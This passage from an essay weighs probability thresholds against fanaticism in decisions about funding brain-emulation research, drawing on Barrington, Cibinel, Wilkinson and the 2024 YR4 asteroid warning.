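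The thresholds also give different answers for real projects. The LessWrong estimate of whether to spend $100 million on emulation technology put the chance that the money brings ems just in time, in a world where they matter, at 0.3% of 1%, or about 1 in 33,000. It put the chance that this also prevents a catastrophe at a tenth of that, about 1 in 330,000. Buffon would ignore both. Condorcet would count the first and ignore the second, so his answer depends on which step of the calculation he applies his threshold to.

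More generally, the result depends on how finely you divide the outcomes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists this first among four objections to ignoring improbable states of the world. Suppose ems have a 3% chance of coming first, spread evenly over 100 possible years and ten possible countries. Each combination of year and country then has a chance of about 1 in 33,000. Buffon would ignore all thousand combinations, and therefore the whole 3%.

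*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests merging neighboring outcomes until each group's probability is above the threshold. The em scenario would then no longer be ignored, since its thousand combinations clearly belong together. But someone has to decide which outcomes count as neighbors. If "ems come first" and "a mugger gives me a quadrillion happy days" can both go in a group called "strange things happen", the mugger's offer can no longer be ignored either. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure either leads to verdicts like the ones it was supposed to prevent or makes preferences cyclic, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

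Barrington also objects that people who treat probabilities below the threshold as zero don't care whether a risk is tiny or a thousand times smaller, or whether it would kill one person or everybody. They also refuse any bet on such an event, however good the odds.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, takes the opposite position. "Fanaticism" is the view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of winning is better than the guaranteed benefit if the prize is large enough. In his main example, you can spend $2,000 on saving one life for certain or on research that will almost certainly fail but might allow infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. He thinks the research is better, though he finds this counterintuitive.

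One of his arguments goes in small steps. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives at a very slightly lower probability seems better still. After about nine million such steps, the probability is below Buffon's 1 in 10,000, and after enough steps it's below any threshold. If each option is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Anyone who disagrees has to say that at some point a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in lives saved.

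Another of Wilkinson's arguments concerns someone who rejects fanaticism and so, in some case, doesn't prefer a long shot to a safe option. She judges each option by the total value of everything that ever happens, and she's extremely unsure how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, which her choice can't affect. Wilkinson shows that if her uncertainty has fat enough tails, the long shot gives her a better chance of reaching any given total, so she has to prefer it. Yet she also knows that if she spent years on archaeology and learned the truth, she would no longer prefer the long shot, whatever she had found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism. The argument has less force for people who judge an action only by the difference it makes, because they can ignore the Indus Valley.

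Wilkinson's position has an equally serious problem. Someone who follows it consistently must give in to the mugger, and must give up any certain good, even saving a billion lives, for a small enough chance of something large enough. She also has no reason to stop at ems, because there will always be a wilder scenario with larger stakes that deserves more of her attention.

He does give a good reason not to rely on intuition about which probabilities are negligible. In studies he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. So a critic who says that a 1% chance of ems is too small to bother with may just be rounding it to zero, as people tend to do.

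### An asteroid and a 1% rule

Astronomers have a threshold that works well. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which coordinates observatories around the world, issues a warning when an asteroid wider than about 10 meters has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. On January 29, 2025, it issued one for 2024 YR4, an asteroid probably 40 to 90 meters wide that might hit on December 22, 2032. WBHM's *Astronomers are tracking an asteroid that could hit Earth in 2032* reports that this was the network's first such warning.

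| Date | Estimated chance of impact |
| --- | --- |
| Late December 2024, soon after discovery | about 0.05% |
| January 27, 2025 | 1.2% |
| January 29 | 1.3% |
| February 18 | 3.1% |
| By February 21 | below 1% |
| February 23 | 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000 |

The early figure comes from Borzych's review for NASA, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), and the last from IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

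The sharp fall doesn't mean the 3.1% was a mistake. Suppose observations show that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 100 Earths long, and the Earth is on that line. The chance of impact is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. When the line gets shorter again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing. When the estimate was 3.1%, there was a 96.9% chance that the asteroid would miss, in which case enough observations would bring the estimate down to zero. Before the fall, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) said that the chance might rise to "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely fall back below 1%.

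This threshold works very differently from Monton's. In December, when the probability was 0.05%, three monitoring systems had already flagged the asteroid, and observers kept tracking it rather than treating the probability as zero. Crossing 1% meant telling governments and asking for more data, a small burden compared with the damage a blast could cause up to 50 kilometers away. Hanson happened to choose 1% for his books too, but the asteroid rule applies only to asteroids above a minimum size, so it takes some account of the stakes.

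### When no physical model supplies the number

Astronomers calculate an asteroid's impact probability from the laws of gravity and the known errors of telescopes. Borzych reports that the three systems' first estimates for 2024 YR4 were within 20% of each other, although the teams evaluated the data differently. Forecasts of emulation-first differ by a factor of six. Astronomers can also test their model every night by checking whether asteroids appear where it predicts.

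The astronomers also knew which observations would settle the question and when they could make them. IAWN's *2024 YR4* records that the James Webb Space Telescope ruled out an impact on the Moon a year later. By contrast, no observation planned for the near future will lower the probability of the emulation-first scenario from 3% to 0.004%.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that this is only a difference of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to use contested expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. That's a good defense of using rough probabilities, but not of a sharp cutoff. A forecaster who puts the probability of ems between 0.1% and 10% can't tell whether it is above the 1% cutoff, and a researcher who wants a grant can easily persuade himself to raise his estimate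 from 0.8% to 1.2%.

When the probability estimate is this uncertain, it makes more sense to let spending rise gradually with the probability. For larger commitments, such as drafting em law, a funder could tie the decision to an observable event, such as a validated emulation of a mouse brain. People could agree that it had happened even if they still disagreed about whether ems had a 1% or 10% chance of coming first.
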